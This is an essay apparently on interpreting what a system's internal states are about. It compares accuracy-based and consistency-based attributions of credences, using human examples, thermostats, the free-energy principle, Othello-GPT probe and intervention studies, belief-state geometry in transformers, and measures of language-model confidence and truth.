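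The content of a sense datum of this kind is true whenever the sense datum occurs, so an interpreter who chose contents by accuracy would have no reason to choose any other kind of content. On the ten evenings when Marta was in state D with a credence of 0.8, it rained on only eight, so the rain reading had an average squared error of 0.16, whereas "This sensation is occurring" would have had an error of 0.04.

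In the discussion below *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong*, Ku gives a different reason for looking beyond sense data. She argues that a system refers to external things because of the way it reasons. On her view, we should attribute a content like "the cause of this and that sensory state" when it explains the brain's dynamics and behaviour better than "this sensory state" does. Her example is reasoning that follows the computer scientist Judea Pearl's axioms for causal models.

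Suppose Marta expects a wet pavement when she hears drumming, but not when she has drummed on the window herself. This exception makes sense if her states are about a common cause of the drumming and the wet pavement, because drumming on a window doesn't make it rain. We would have to describe the exception separately if her states were only about sensations. As with the flashlight test for the horse detector, the evidence for what her states are about is how her expectations fit together.

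Whether Marta is wrong on the sprinkler evenings still depends on the exact description. If D means "something is causing this sensation", she is right every time. If D means "the usual common cause of this sensation and wet pavements is present", she is wrong when the sprinkler is on and the pavement is dry. Even the longer description doesn't distinguish rain from a raincloud, which is also a common cause of the drumming and the wet pavement. To distinguish them, the interpreter would need to find more of Marta's reasoning to include.

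On Ku's view, which she calls neo-descriptivist, an expression has an intension, roughly a function that gives its referent in each possible world. The expressions "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" may apply to exactly the same animals in our world, so beliefs that use one or the other can have the same squared error. Their intensions differ because some possible creatures have a heart but no kidney. An interpreter can find evidence of the difference in how people reason with the two expressions.

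The forum reader who noticed the squared error also worried that people's models may not match the world, and that what best fits a model may not be what the person means. For example, Elsie fits Emanuel's beliefs about "her" much better than Celia does. Ku's starting point helps here, because if Emanuel's description begins with "the person causing these sensations", it refers to Celia however wrong the rest is.

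### Heaters and air conditioners

In the discussion of Ku's talk, one commenter objected that desires are about the real world, so we can't identify them from the brain alone. The commenter's example was a thermostat in which a metal spring opens or closes a switch. We can't say what the thermostat's goal is until we know whether the switch controls a heater or an air conditioner. With two such thermostats, we would have to check what each one controls to tell whether their goals are consistent.

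Suppose the thermostat's switch closes whenever the room is colder than 18 degrees. If the switch turns on a heater, the thermostat behaves as though it wants the room to be warmer. If it turns on an air conditioner, the thermostat makes a cold room colder. We might interpret the closed switch as a credence of 0.9 that the room is colder than 18 degrees. That credence would have a squared error of 0.01 with either device, so we could not use accuracy to tell which goal the thermostat had.

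Ku replied that the simplest systems with contents refer only to their own sensory states. If so, the thermostat presumably has the same content in both houses. She also argued that intensions don't depend on the external world, which makes them suitable for explaining behaviour by what happens inside the brain. Explaining behaviour by external reference might look like action at a distance.

The commenter also described a superintelligence that had never met a human. If it first found a wireheaded man, with a device directly stimulating his brain's pleasure centres, it might conclude that humans value pleasurable brain states. If it first found humans in their ancestral environment, it might conclude that they value nutritious food or healthy babies. The brains would be basically the same. Ku has a fairly good answer, because her method considers how a brain would respond to all possible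 inputs, not just the ones it has received. The wireheaded man may still be disposed to look for food if someone removes the device. Considering all possible inputs doesn't help with the thermostat, since there is nothing more to find inside it.

The commenter then said that the real disagreement was about whom an explanation is better for, which we have to specify when we say that one content gives a better explanation than another. Laplace's demon is an imaginary being that knows the complete physical state of the world and can predict everything from the laws of physics. It could predict which button a person will press better than any psychologist, and would not need to attribute beliefs or desires. The commenter would want the demon to use the commenter's own standards for attributing mental states.

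Ku had already answered a related worry by saying she is a functionalist. On this view, physical states count as beliefs or desires when they play the right role, and those beliefs and desires are real. Her compression criterion also gives a partial answer to the question about the demon. The demon can work out which description of the brain is shorter, even though it doesn't need a shorter one. The answer is only partial because the length of a description depends on the language. Switching from one general-purpose programming language to another changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed amount. That difference may not matter when comparing a good interpretation of a whole brain with a terrible one, but it could decide between close rivals, such as "rain" and "rain or sprinkler".

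### Credences that follow Bayes' rule

Virgo and colleagues accept that the observer has some choice of interpretation. They begin with a machine, which is anything with a set of internal states, a set of possible inputs, and a probability γ(y′ | y, s) of moving from state y to state y′ on input s. To interpret the machine, we choose a set of hidden states of the world, an interpretation map ψ, and a model κ. The map gives each internal state a probability distribution over the hidden states. The model gives the probability κ(h′, s | h) that the world will change from h to h′ and the machine will receive input s. We attribute the model to the machine, so it need not be true.

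When the machine is in state y, the credences it has now and the model together imply credences about what will happen next:

P_y(h′, s) = Σ_h ψ(h | y) κ(h′, s | h)

If we add these up over h′, we get P_y(s), the machine's credence that its next input will be s. The interpretation is consistent if, whenever the machine can move from y to y′ on input s,

P_y(h′, s) = P_y(s) ψ(h′ | y′)

Dividing both sides by P_y(s) gives Bayes' rule. So the credences we assign to the new state must be the ones a Bayesian would have after updating the old credences on the input.

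Suppose a machine moves to state 1 whenever it hears drumming and to state 2 whenever it hears nothing. We interpret it as having credences about whether it is raining, and we attribute to it a model in which each evening has a 50% chance of rain, whatever happened the evening before, and drumming occurs on 80% of rainy evenings and 20% of dry ones. Whichever state the machine is in, its credence in "rain and drumming" for the next evening is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and its credence in drumming is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. After drumming, its credence in rain should therefore be 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The same calculation for silence gives 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. So the interpretation is consistent if state 1 is a credence of 0.8 in rain and state 2 is a credence of 0.2.

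The requirement excludes some interpretations. Suppose we change the model so that there is a 90% chance that tomorrow's weather will be the same as today's. If the machine then hears drumming, its credence in rain should rise from 0.8 to about 0.92, or from 0.2 to about 0.58. But the machine moves to state 1 in both cases, and one state can't represent two credences. We therefore can't interpret it as having these credences and believing that wet weather tends to last, because its state doesn't retain enough information about the past.

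### Consistent but inaccurate credences

In the first model, we can replace 80% and 20% with r and 1 − r, for any r from 0 to 1. The same calculation then gives a credence in rain of r after drumming and 1 − r after silence, so all these interpretations are consistent, but their accuracy varies a lot. If it actually rains on 80% of the evenings with drumming and 20% of the others, the average squared error is (r − 0.8)² + 0.16.

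| r | Credence in rain after drumming | After silence | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.20 |

Virgo and colleagues designed their definition to allow for consistent beliefs that are wrong, so it depends only on how the machine responds to inputs. They mention systems that reason correctly in one environment but end up in another where the same inferences fail. Suppose someone moves our machine to a house where the neighbour runs a sprinkler on dry evenings, and it rains on 20% of the evenings with drumming and 80% of the others. The interpretation with r = 0.8 is still consistent there, but its squared error rises to 0.52. If we chose r by accuracy, we would now have to choose 0.2 and say that the same state of the same machine had become a credence of 0.2 in rain.

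If we use both tests, first finding the consistent interpretations and then choosing the most accurate, the machine's credences will come from the weather record, as Marta's did when the interpreter could choose them. If we can also vary the contents, the most accurate choice is a credence of 1 in "there has just been drumming" after drumming, and 0 after silence. This interpretation is consistent and has a squared error of zero, but like Ku's sense data, it is about the input itself.

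Consistency also doesn't determine what the hidden states are. The equation would be the same if we relabelled "rain" as "sprinkler", or swapped Billy with the Taj Mahal throughout.

### Two beliefs about a coin

Some of the surviving interpretations are less contrived. Virgo and colleagues describe a machine that counts two kinds of input, which we can think of as heads and tails. On one interpretation, it is estimating the bias of a coin, which could be anything from 0 to 1. If it starts by treating all biases as equally likely, then after h heads and t tails its credence that the next toss will be heads is (h + 1)/(h + t + 2).

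A second machine stores only the difference between the two counts, k = h − t. It has a consistent interpretation on which there are just two possibilities, that the coin lands heads 75% or 25% of the time. If these start out equally likely, the credence in the 75% possibility is 3^k/(1 + 3^k). Since the first machine's two counts determine their difference, this is also a consistent interpretation of the first machine.

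The two interpretations give the first machine different credences about the next toss. After four heads and two tails, its credence in heads is 5/8 = 0.625 on the first interpretation. On the second, k is 2, so its credence that the coin favours heads is 0.9, and its credence in heads on the next toss is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70. If the coin lands heads 75% of the time, the expected squared error for that toss is 0.203 on the first interpretation and 0.190 on the second. If the coin is fair, the figures are 0.266 and 0.290. So if we choose the interpretation by accuracy, what the machine believes about coins depends on the bias of the coin being tossed.

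Virgo and colleagues think we can't choose between rival consistent interpretations by looking only at the machine's internal dynamics. They leave open that the wider context could settle the choice, for instance if the machine's designer intended one interpretation or evolution selected for it. Choosing on that basis is close to teleosemantics, and it would give the same answer whether or not the coin was fair.

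### Noise and impossible inputs

Every machine has at least one consistent interpretation, because we can always choose a model with only one hidden state. Under that interpretation, the machine is certain of the only possibility. For many machines, no better interpretation exists. If every internal state can follow every other on every input, however rarely, the machine must have the same credences in every state.

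To see why, suppose noise sends the machine that listens for drumming to the wrong state 1% of the time. Either state can now follow drumming, so both must have the same credence, the one a Bayesian would have after drumming. This holds even though one of the transitions is very unlikely, because in a finite machine the equation depends only on which transitions are possible.

Accuracy is much less sensitive to noise. With r = 0.8 and the original weather, the 1% of errors would raise the average squared error from 0.16 to only about 0.164. It seems much more natural to say that the noisy machine still has beliefs about rain and occasionally makes a mistake. Brains are noisy too, so the exact version of the test is probably too strict for them. Virgo and colleagues expect that one could write similar equations for systems that only approximately follow Bayes' rule.

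In another respect the test is very permissive. Suppose a machine is certain that the hidden state is h₁, and its model implies that h₁ always produces the input s₁. If it then receives a different input, P_y(s) is zero, so both sides of the equation are zero and any new credences satisfy it. The machine may even choose its next state at random. Virgo and colleagues compare this to being able to deduce anything from a contradiction.

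### Adding goals

The machines discussed so far have beliefs but no goals. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* adds goals, but ignores internal states and considers only how a system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs. The theorist attributes to the system a "teleo-environment", an imagined environment together with an event that counts as success. The attribution is permissible if the system's behaviour gives it the best possible chance of succeeding at least once in that environment. As with κ, the environment need not resemble the real one.

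Every system has a permissible attribution of this sort, since any behaviour is optimal if success doesn't depend on what the system does. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), proves that any deterministic behaviour is also the only optimal behaviour for some teleo-environment. We can suppose that the system loses all chance of success if it ever does anything else. On this reading, Marta takes her umbrella because she believes that leaving it behind would ruin her chances forever. The first paper acknowledges that such explanations are rarely useful, and that the framework has no way to rank the permissible attributions. Ku's compression criterion might help, because an environment in which every departure from Marta's actual behaviour ruins her chances takes at least as long to describe as the behaviour itself.

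Combining beliefs with goals also changes how the attributed beliefs update. In an example from the first paper, an agent succeeds on the first step with probability 0.9 and enters environment X. Otherwise, it enters environment Y. It can't tell which environment it is in. Action A leads to success in X, and action B leads to success in Y. Since the agent only has to succeed once, its choice of action matters only if the first step failed and it is in Y, so it should choose B.

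We can explain this choice by saying that the agent updates as though it knew it had not yet succeeded, and is therefore certain that it is in Y. The paper calls this value-laden filtering. Alternatively, we can change the environment we attribute to the agent so that a second success is impossible. The agent can then have an ordinary Bayesian credence of 0.1 in Y and still choose B. Both interpretations explain the agent's behaviour equally well, but accuracy favours the second. If the world works as the example describes, the expected squared error of the credence in Y is 0.9 on the first interpretation and 0.09 on the second.

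Even value-laden filtering isn't always possible for agents with limited memory. In a simple version of the absent-minded driver problem, a driver needs to take the second exit from a motorway but can't remember whether he has passed the first. If he always turns off, he takes the first exit, and if he never does, he misses both. His best strategy is to turn off with probability one half at each exit, which succeeds a quarter of the time. According to the first paper, no attribution that updates by value-laden filtering fits the optimal behaviour in the version it considers.

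*Formalising the intentional stance 1* also can't distinguish beliefs that are true in the same possible worlds. In the paper's example, someone who thinks a jar holds seven biscuits may have no opinion about whether the square of that number is 49, but the framework treats the two beliefs alike. Squared error has the same limitation.

A related theorem applies to thermostats and other systems that keep something under control. In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby argued that anything that regulates a system well must be a model of it, but researchers have since built many robots and simulated creatures that do tasks without any apparent model. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment that it updates from its inputs. Under this interpretation,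 the apparent counterexamples do have models, but trivial ones. Because the observer imposes the model, the theorem gives some support to the commenter on Ku's talk, at least about thermostats.

### Contents from the free-energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle is a more ambitious attempt to get beliefs from physics. It describes a living system as having a statistical boundary between its internal states and the world outside. The internal states then appear to infer what is happening outside. Ramstead, Friston and Hipólito (2020) argue in *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics?* that this lets us assign contents to an organism's internal states.

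They list four generally accepted requirements for explanations in terms of representation. Such an explanation should fit the practice of cognitive science, allow for misrepresentation, assign definite contents in a principled way, and avoid assuming the notion of content that it is meant to explain. They also repeat the philosopher William Ramsey's warning that responding selectively to something isn't enough to represent it. Skin gets darker in the sun, for example, but few people would say that it represents the sun.

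Ramstead and colleagues propose a compromise between two views on which we needn't take representations to be fully real. The first, from Frances Egan, is that the contents that matter for explanation are mathematical, and the second is that representations are useful fictions. They call their position organism-centred fictionalism, but they think it still supports talk of what an organism's states are about.

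Virgo and colleagues describe how some versions of the theory assign a belief to an internal state. We first find the sensory state that produces this internal state on average, and then the average external state that accompanies that sensory state. The belief is a bell curve centred on this average external state. For example, suppose the average internal state is twice the sensory state, and the average distance to a predator, in metres, is three times the sensory state. An internal state of 4 then corresponds to a sensory state of 2, so it is a belief that the predator is about 6 metres away.

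This average is also the estimate of the distance with the least squared error, given the sensory state, so the theory builds accuracy into the contents. The animal can be wrong on a particular occasion, because the predator may be 9 metres away, but its estimates can't be systematically too low in its usual surroundings. If it always runs as though predators were closer than they are, we have to explain this by its caution, not its beliefs. If it lived where the average distance was five times the sensory state, the same internal state would be a belief that the predator is 10 metres away.

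A consistent Bayesian interpretation can allow the animal to be systematically wrong, but other interpretations will usually be just as consistent. The free-energy principle gives beliefs more definite contents by relying on the environment in which the animal actually lives. This requires assuming that the animal and its surroundings have stable long-run probabilities, which Virgo and colleagues don't need to assume. They also don't know whether beliefs assigned in this way satisfy any consistency equation of their own. But they suggest that an important idea behind the principle may be that the best model to attribute to a system is the one that most closely matches its true environment. This is very close to choosing the interpretation by its accuracy, and it would have the same difficulty with the machine that someone moved to the house with the sprinkler.

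## Neural networks trained on games and hidden processes

Virgo and colleagues designed their machines, so they could write down every transition. Researchers can also record every internal state of an artificial neural network, but training sets the network's parameters automatically, and nobody decides in advance what its states will be about. To find out what they are about, researchers often train a probe, a small model that estimates a chosen quantity from some of the network's internal activity. They score the probe's estimates against the facts, so comparing two probes can amount to choosing between two interpretations by accuracy.

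### Two ways to label an Othello board

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. A player who traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own flips the trapped discs to their own colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network called Othello-GPT to predict legal moves from the moves already played. Its input was a list of squares, such as C5 or F4, with no information about the rules, the colours or the board. After training on 20 million random games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorisation can't explain this, because a copy trained without any of the games that open with C5, one of four possible first moves, had an error rate of only 0.02%.

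Each of the network's eight layers produces 512 numbers, called activations, at each point in the game. Li and colleagues trained probes to estimate from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. A linear probe can only add up the activations with fixed weights. The best linear probe got 20.4% of the squares wrong, not much better than the 26.7% on an untrained network. A nonlinear probe, which has one extra layer of its own, got only 1.7% wrong on the trained network and still about 25% on the untrained one. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

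Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network with different labels. Their probe estimated whether the disc on a square belonged to the current player ("mine") or the opponent ("yours"). These are the best accuracies in their comparison.

| Probe | Labels | Squares correct |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
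| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The figure of 75% is about what a probe would score if it identified every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc. On average, about half of the squares are empty, and an empty square is easy to recognise because nobody has played there.

To see why the linear probe has to guess, let m be 1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let s be 1 if the current player is black and −1 if the current player is white. The product m × s is then 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. Within each colour, m and s are each 1 half the time and −1 half the time, so no weighted sum of them can separate black discs from white ones. But a nonlinear probe can calculate |m + s| − 1, which equals m × s.

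Accuracy distinguishes the two interpretations if each state must have the same content throughout the game. Suppose a state of the network is a credence of 0.9 when the disc on E6 belongs to the current player and 0.1 when it belongs to the opponent. If its content is "the disc on E6 is mine", its squared error is 0.01. If its content is "the disc on E6 is black", its squared error is 0.01 on black's turns and 0.81 on white's, for an average of 0.41. But if the interpreter may use one rule on black's turns and the opposite rule on white's, as the nonlinear probe in effect does, "black" also scores 0.01. So the result depends on how complicated a mapping we allow, much as the Akaike criterion depended on how many parameters a model had.

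Evidence besides the probes' scores also supports "mine" and "yours". Nanda and colleagues found parts of the network that respond only to the current player's moves, and others that respond only to the opponent's. The labels also suit the rules, since whether a move is legal depends on which discs are one's own. Researchers can only score the labels they think of, and Nanda and colleagues treat the earlier choice of black and white as an example of the danger of projecting our preconceptions onto a network. Filan, in *Peter Hase on LLM Beliefs and Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, raises a similar worry about research that looked for the concept of stripes in a vision network by comparing its activations for striped and unstriped images.

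### When the probe does the work

The nonlinear probe can recover a disc's colour even if no state of the network is about colour, because it can compute the colour from two things the network does represent. A flexible probe might also memorise the answers. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a check for this, noting that a probe's results depend on its own ability as well as on the representations it is given.

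Suppose a probe has to determine from a language model's activations whether each word in a text is a noun, a verb and so on. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes how to build a control task for such a probe. We first give every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "walk" might always count as an adverb, and then relabel the whole text accordingly. The model can't have learned these labels in training, so a probe that predicts them must have learned them itself. The selectivity of the probe is

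selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were about as accurate as nonlinear ones at identifying parts of speech, but more selective.

Others questioned the design of the control tasks. Pimentel and colleagues pointed out in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) that "love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but in a control task it always has the same label. The best strategy is therefore pure memorisation, which makes the task unlike natural language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe scored 74.5% on the control task, only 19.8 percentage points below its score on the real one. By this measure it was the least selective of the probes compared, although another test had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that activations contain nothing useful for a random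 task. Activations usually show which word is present, which is all a probe needs to look up a random label.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes scoring a probe by how short a description of the correct labels it allows, given the activations. A probe that needs a lot of training data or a complicated rule gets a worse score.

Researchers were still using control tasks in 2026. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says that when selectivity is low, we can't tell whether a probe has relied on irrelevant features. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the method to language models' step-by-step reasoning. Its probes predict which internal states will work when researchers copy them into another computation. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could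 do well just by recognising how early a state is. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

These controls probably wouldn't have settled how to label the Othello board. Memorising random labels for millions of positions is hard, but multiplying m by s takes only two extra units per square. A nonlinear probe for black and white could therefore have high selectivity even if it computes the colour itself.

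### Changing the board inside the network

Even if a probe only extracts information, its success doesn't show that the network uses that information. Li and colleagues tested whether it does by adjusting the activations in the middle of a game, in small steps, until the nonlinear probe reported a board with one disc changed. They then let the network finish its calculation, compared the legal moves on the altered board with an equal number of the network's top predictions, and counted each move that appeared on only one list as an error. The average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone.

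Nanda and colleagues did the same with their linear probe, but only had to add a fixed list of numbers to the activations:

x′ = x + αv

Here x is the list of activations, v is the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty", and α sets the size of the change. Changing a disc's owner this way produced an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the change. Removing a disc produced an average of 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73 without the change.

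In these experiments, the interpretation that makes the network's credences more accurate is worse at predicting its moves. Suppose the disc on E6 is yours, and the researchers add the direction for "mine". If we interpret the altered state as a credence of 0.9 that the disc is mine, its squared error is 0.81. If we interpret it as a credence of 0.9 that the disc is yours, the error is 0.01. But the network now predicts moves that would be legal if the disc were mine. The first interpretation, on which the network is wrong about the board, predicts its moves with about 0.1 errors, compared with about 2.7 for the second. Most people would presumably say that the researchers have made the network misrepresent the board. An interpreter who minimised squared error on the altered positions alone would miss this.

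The interventions are less useful for choosing between "mine" and "black". In any one position, changing a disc's colour also changes its owner, and altering the activations had the expected effect with either probe. The linear probe's advantage is that one direction means "mine" whichever colour the current player has, whereas a direction for "black" would have to reverse on every turn.

Nanda and colleagues also found that the network's representation of the board doesn't explain all of its behavior. In the second half of the game, the legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board does. They suggest that there may be simpler ways to find the legal moves when few squares are empty, and that the network contains more than one mechanism. Changing the represented board still changes the network's predictions late in the game, with an average of 0.11 errors against 1.99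 without the intervention. But the probes also become less accurate then, and it is unclear whether the network has difficulty computing the board or doesn't need all of it. The probes' accuracy doesn't distinguish between these cases, though only the first would involve a mistake about the board.

More recent work supports the claim that networks learn the board. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They matched the models' internal features to the board without supervision, reporting up to 99% accuracy, and found that the models had learned very similar features. This makes it less likely that the original result was specific to one network or one probe.

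### The board or the list of moves

The network receives moves, and the moves determine the board, so "the disc on E6 is mine" has the same truth value in every game as "the moves so far are of a kind that leaves my disc on E6". This is another case of the distality problem, and neither accuracy nor any probe trained on real games can distinguish between the two contents.

One of Li and colleagues' experiments gives some reason to think that the network's states are about the board rather than the moves. In 1,000 of their test cases, no legal series of moves could produce the altered board. The network still predicted the moves that would be legal on it, with an average of 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the intervention. Its predictions fit an unusual but coherent arrangement of discs, which is what its states describe if they are about the board. If they are about the moves, they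 describe an impossible game in these cases.

A version of Putnam's swap is still possible. Rotating an Othello board by 180 degrees moves C5 to F4 and D6 to E3, and turns every legal game into another legal game. If we rename the squares this way in our interpretation of both the network's inputs and its internal states, every statement about the board keeps its truth value, so the new interpretation is exactly as accurate as the old one. Interventions can't distinguish the two interpretations either, because we would rename the predicted moves too.

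No one played the random games on a physical board, so it may not matter which interpretation we choose. But when a network is trained on championship games, its training data contains "C5" because a player put a disc on a particular square. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that a network's internal states have meaning of their own when they stand in suitable causal and historical relations to the world. They think some language models meet this condition, particularly those fine-tuned with human feedback. On such a view, the players' records could help determine which square a state is about, even though the records don't affect the accuracy score.

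### The credences of an ideal observer

The Othello probes output probabilities, but these are the probes' credences and may not be the network's. A complete list of moves also leaves no uncertainty about the board. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for credences in networks that predict sequences generated by a hidden process.

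They generated the sequences with hidden Markov models, which move between hidden states with fixed probabilities and emit a symbol, called a token, at each step. One of their examples repeatedly emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit. Its hidden states, S₀, S₁ and Sᵣ, correspond to these three stages. An observer who knows how the process works but not where it started begins with a credence of 1/3 in each state. Suppose the first token is 0. The process was either in S₀, which always emits 0, or in Sᵣ, which emits 0 half the time. S₀ is twice as likely, so the observer now has a credence of 2/3 that the process has moved from S₀ to S₁ and 1/3 that it has moved from Sᵣ to S₀.

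In general, if η is the observer's list of credences and the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ contains the probabilities of emitting token x and moving to each state, the new credences are

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

where **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator makes the credences add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule again. The following table gives the results for a few short sequences.

| Tokens seen | Credence in S₀ | In S₁ | In Sᵣ | Probability that the next token is 1 |
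|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The observer is certain about the hidden state after "0, 1" but not after "1, 0", yet she makes the same prediction about the next token both times. The difference matters one step later, because the token that follows "0, 1" and the random bit must be 0. A network that discarded the difference because it didn't affect the next token would do worse at predicting the one after that.

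In their main experiment, Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network used for most language models, on a process with three hidden states and three tokens. For every possible sequence of up to ten tokens, they calculated the ideal observer's credences, b, and recorded the 64 activations, a, in the network's final layer. They then found the matrix W and the list of constants c that minimised

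Σ ‖b − (Wa + c)‖²

For this process, the ideal credences form a fractal when plotted in a triangle where each corner stands for certainty about one of the hidden states. The fitted map recovered this fractal from the activations with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

Several checks suggest that the fit isn't an accident. The pattern emerged gradually during training, and the error fell as the network's predictions improved. A map fitted to 20% of the data also worked on the other 80%. When Shai and colleagues shuffled the ideal credences among the sequences, the map fitted to them sent everything to the centre of the triangle, as one would expect if the activations contain no information about the shuffled credences, because the best guess is then their average.

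A second process emits two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. Its ideal observer has 36 possible sets of credences, many of which give the same prediction for the next token. Shai and colleagues couldn't recover the credences from any single layer, but could from all the layers combined. They also compared the distances between the network's representations with the distances between the observer's credences. The R², which is 1 for a perfect linear relationship, was 0.95. For distances between next-token predictions, it was only 0.31. The network therefore represents more information than it needs to predict the next token.

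### What the linear map assumes

The squared error in this experiment measures how far the decoded credences are from the ideal observer's. The map that minimizes it also makes the decoded credences most accurate about the hidden states, provided each sequence counts in proportion to how often it occurs. This follows from the proof of strict propriety, which shows that a decoded credence's expected squared error about the hidden states is its squared distance from the ideal credence plus a term that doesn't depend on the map. In effect, Shai and colleagues chose the most accurate linear interpretation.

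But they calculated the target from the process and had no independent evidence of the network's own credences. When an interpreter could choose Marta's credences freely, they always matched the weather record. Here the interpreter has much less freedom, because the same 195 numbers in W and c have to work for almost 90,000 sequences, and a network that had learned nothing about the process wouldn't pass this test.

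But the map can still hide some kinds of error. Suppose the network is underconfident, and all its credences are halfway between the ideal ones and 1/3. Where the ideal observer has credences of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the network has about 0.57, 0.22 and 0.22. The best map would double every distance from 1/3 and give 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The network's underconfidence would make its predictions worse unless a later step also doubled the distances, in which case we would face the same choice as between p and √p.

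The sequences don't fully determine the hidden states either. Shai and colleagues note that infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same sequences. They expect networks to learn credences about the states of a minimal one, which is reasonable for an efficient predictor but doesn't follow from accuracy. If the credences for one model are a linear function of those for another, a perfect linear fit to the second also gives a perfect linear fit to the first.

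Shai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether the network uses the decoded credences to perform Bayesian updating, so their study has no equivalent of the Othello interventions. They also mention a hand-built transformer that predicts the second process perfectly but doesn't represent the ideal credences linearly. Good predictions therefore don't guarantee that a linear map can recover those credences.

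Their processes had at most five hidden states, but natural language or a realistic board game would have far more states than a network has activations. They suggest that a large network would have to compress its credences. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) cites several later papers on the subject, including *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026). A network can save space by factoring, which means keeping separate credences about independent parts of the world. If two independent parts have three possible states each, credences over all nine combinations require eight independent numbers, because the nine must sum to one. Separate credences about each part require only two numbers each, or four in total.

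### Asking a language model how confident it is

With a language model, researchers can't calculate an ideal observer's credences, so they have looked for evidence of the model's own. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, discuss three common methods: asking the model how confident it is, asking the same question many times and counting how often each answer comes up, and reading the probability the model gives to the word "Yes". They argue that scientists who use these methods mean literally that the model has credences. They think models may well have them, but that the evidence is inconclusive and the methods may not measure them.

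The model's reports are unreliable because it has learned to imitate human language, and because it chooses its words partly at random. If it reports 75% on one occasion, it might have reported 90% on another. Asking many times helps with this, but the distribution of answers depends on settings that the user controls. One of these is the temperature, T. The model calculates a score x for each possible next token, and the probability of token k is

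p_k = e^(x_k/T) / Σ e^(x_i/T)

Suppose the only possible answers are "Yes" and "No", and "Yes" has a probability of 0.75 when T is 1.

| Temperature | Probability of "Yes" | Squared error if "Yes" is true | If "Yes" is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.40 |

Choosing the temperature that makes the model most accurate over many questions would be another way of taking its credences from the facts. Keeling and Street suggest using the training temperature, typically 1. That choice isn't arbitrary, but they say we still lack a positive reason to think the distribution of answers reflects the model's credences.

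Using output probabilities directly raises a different problem, because they belong to tokens, while credences are in propositions. The model might answer "Yes", "sure" or "absolutely", so we could add up the probabilities of all the affirmative words. But it also gives probability to "probably" and "perhaps", and it is unclear how to combine 0.7 for "Yes" with 0.12 for "probably". The probabilities can also change when we rephrase the question without changing its meaning. We have to solve these problems before we can calculate a score, because they affect which numbers x_i we put into S(g).

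### Four standards for a belief

Researchers can also look for a model's beliefs in its activations. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four standards for counting an internal representation as a belief. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree. The first is accuracy. On questions where we expect the model to know the answer, the beliefs we read from the activations should mostly be true, and credences should do well on a strictly proper score. They connect this standard with the principle of charity and argue that true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. They say that requiring only reasonable beliefs might be better philosophy but is much harder to test.

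Herrmann and Levinstein have experimental evidence that accuracy isn't enough. Azaria and Mitchell had trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether a statement was true. Their datasets included statements like "Penguins can fly", but no negations like "Penguins cannot fly". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements about common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after some further training on negations. The probes had evidently found something that correlated with truth in the original data but was not truth.

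A hypothetical example is a state that shows whether the main words in a sentence usually go together. Suppose its strength is 0.9 for "Paris" and "capital of France", and 0.1 for "Rome" and "capital of France". A probe could treat this strength as a credence that the sentence is true, with a squared error of 0.01 on affirmative sentences. But the false sentence "Paris is not the capital of France" also gets 0.9. If half the sentences in a dataset are negations, the mean squared error rises to 0.41.

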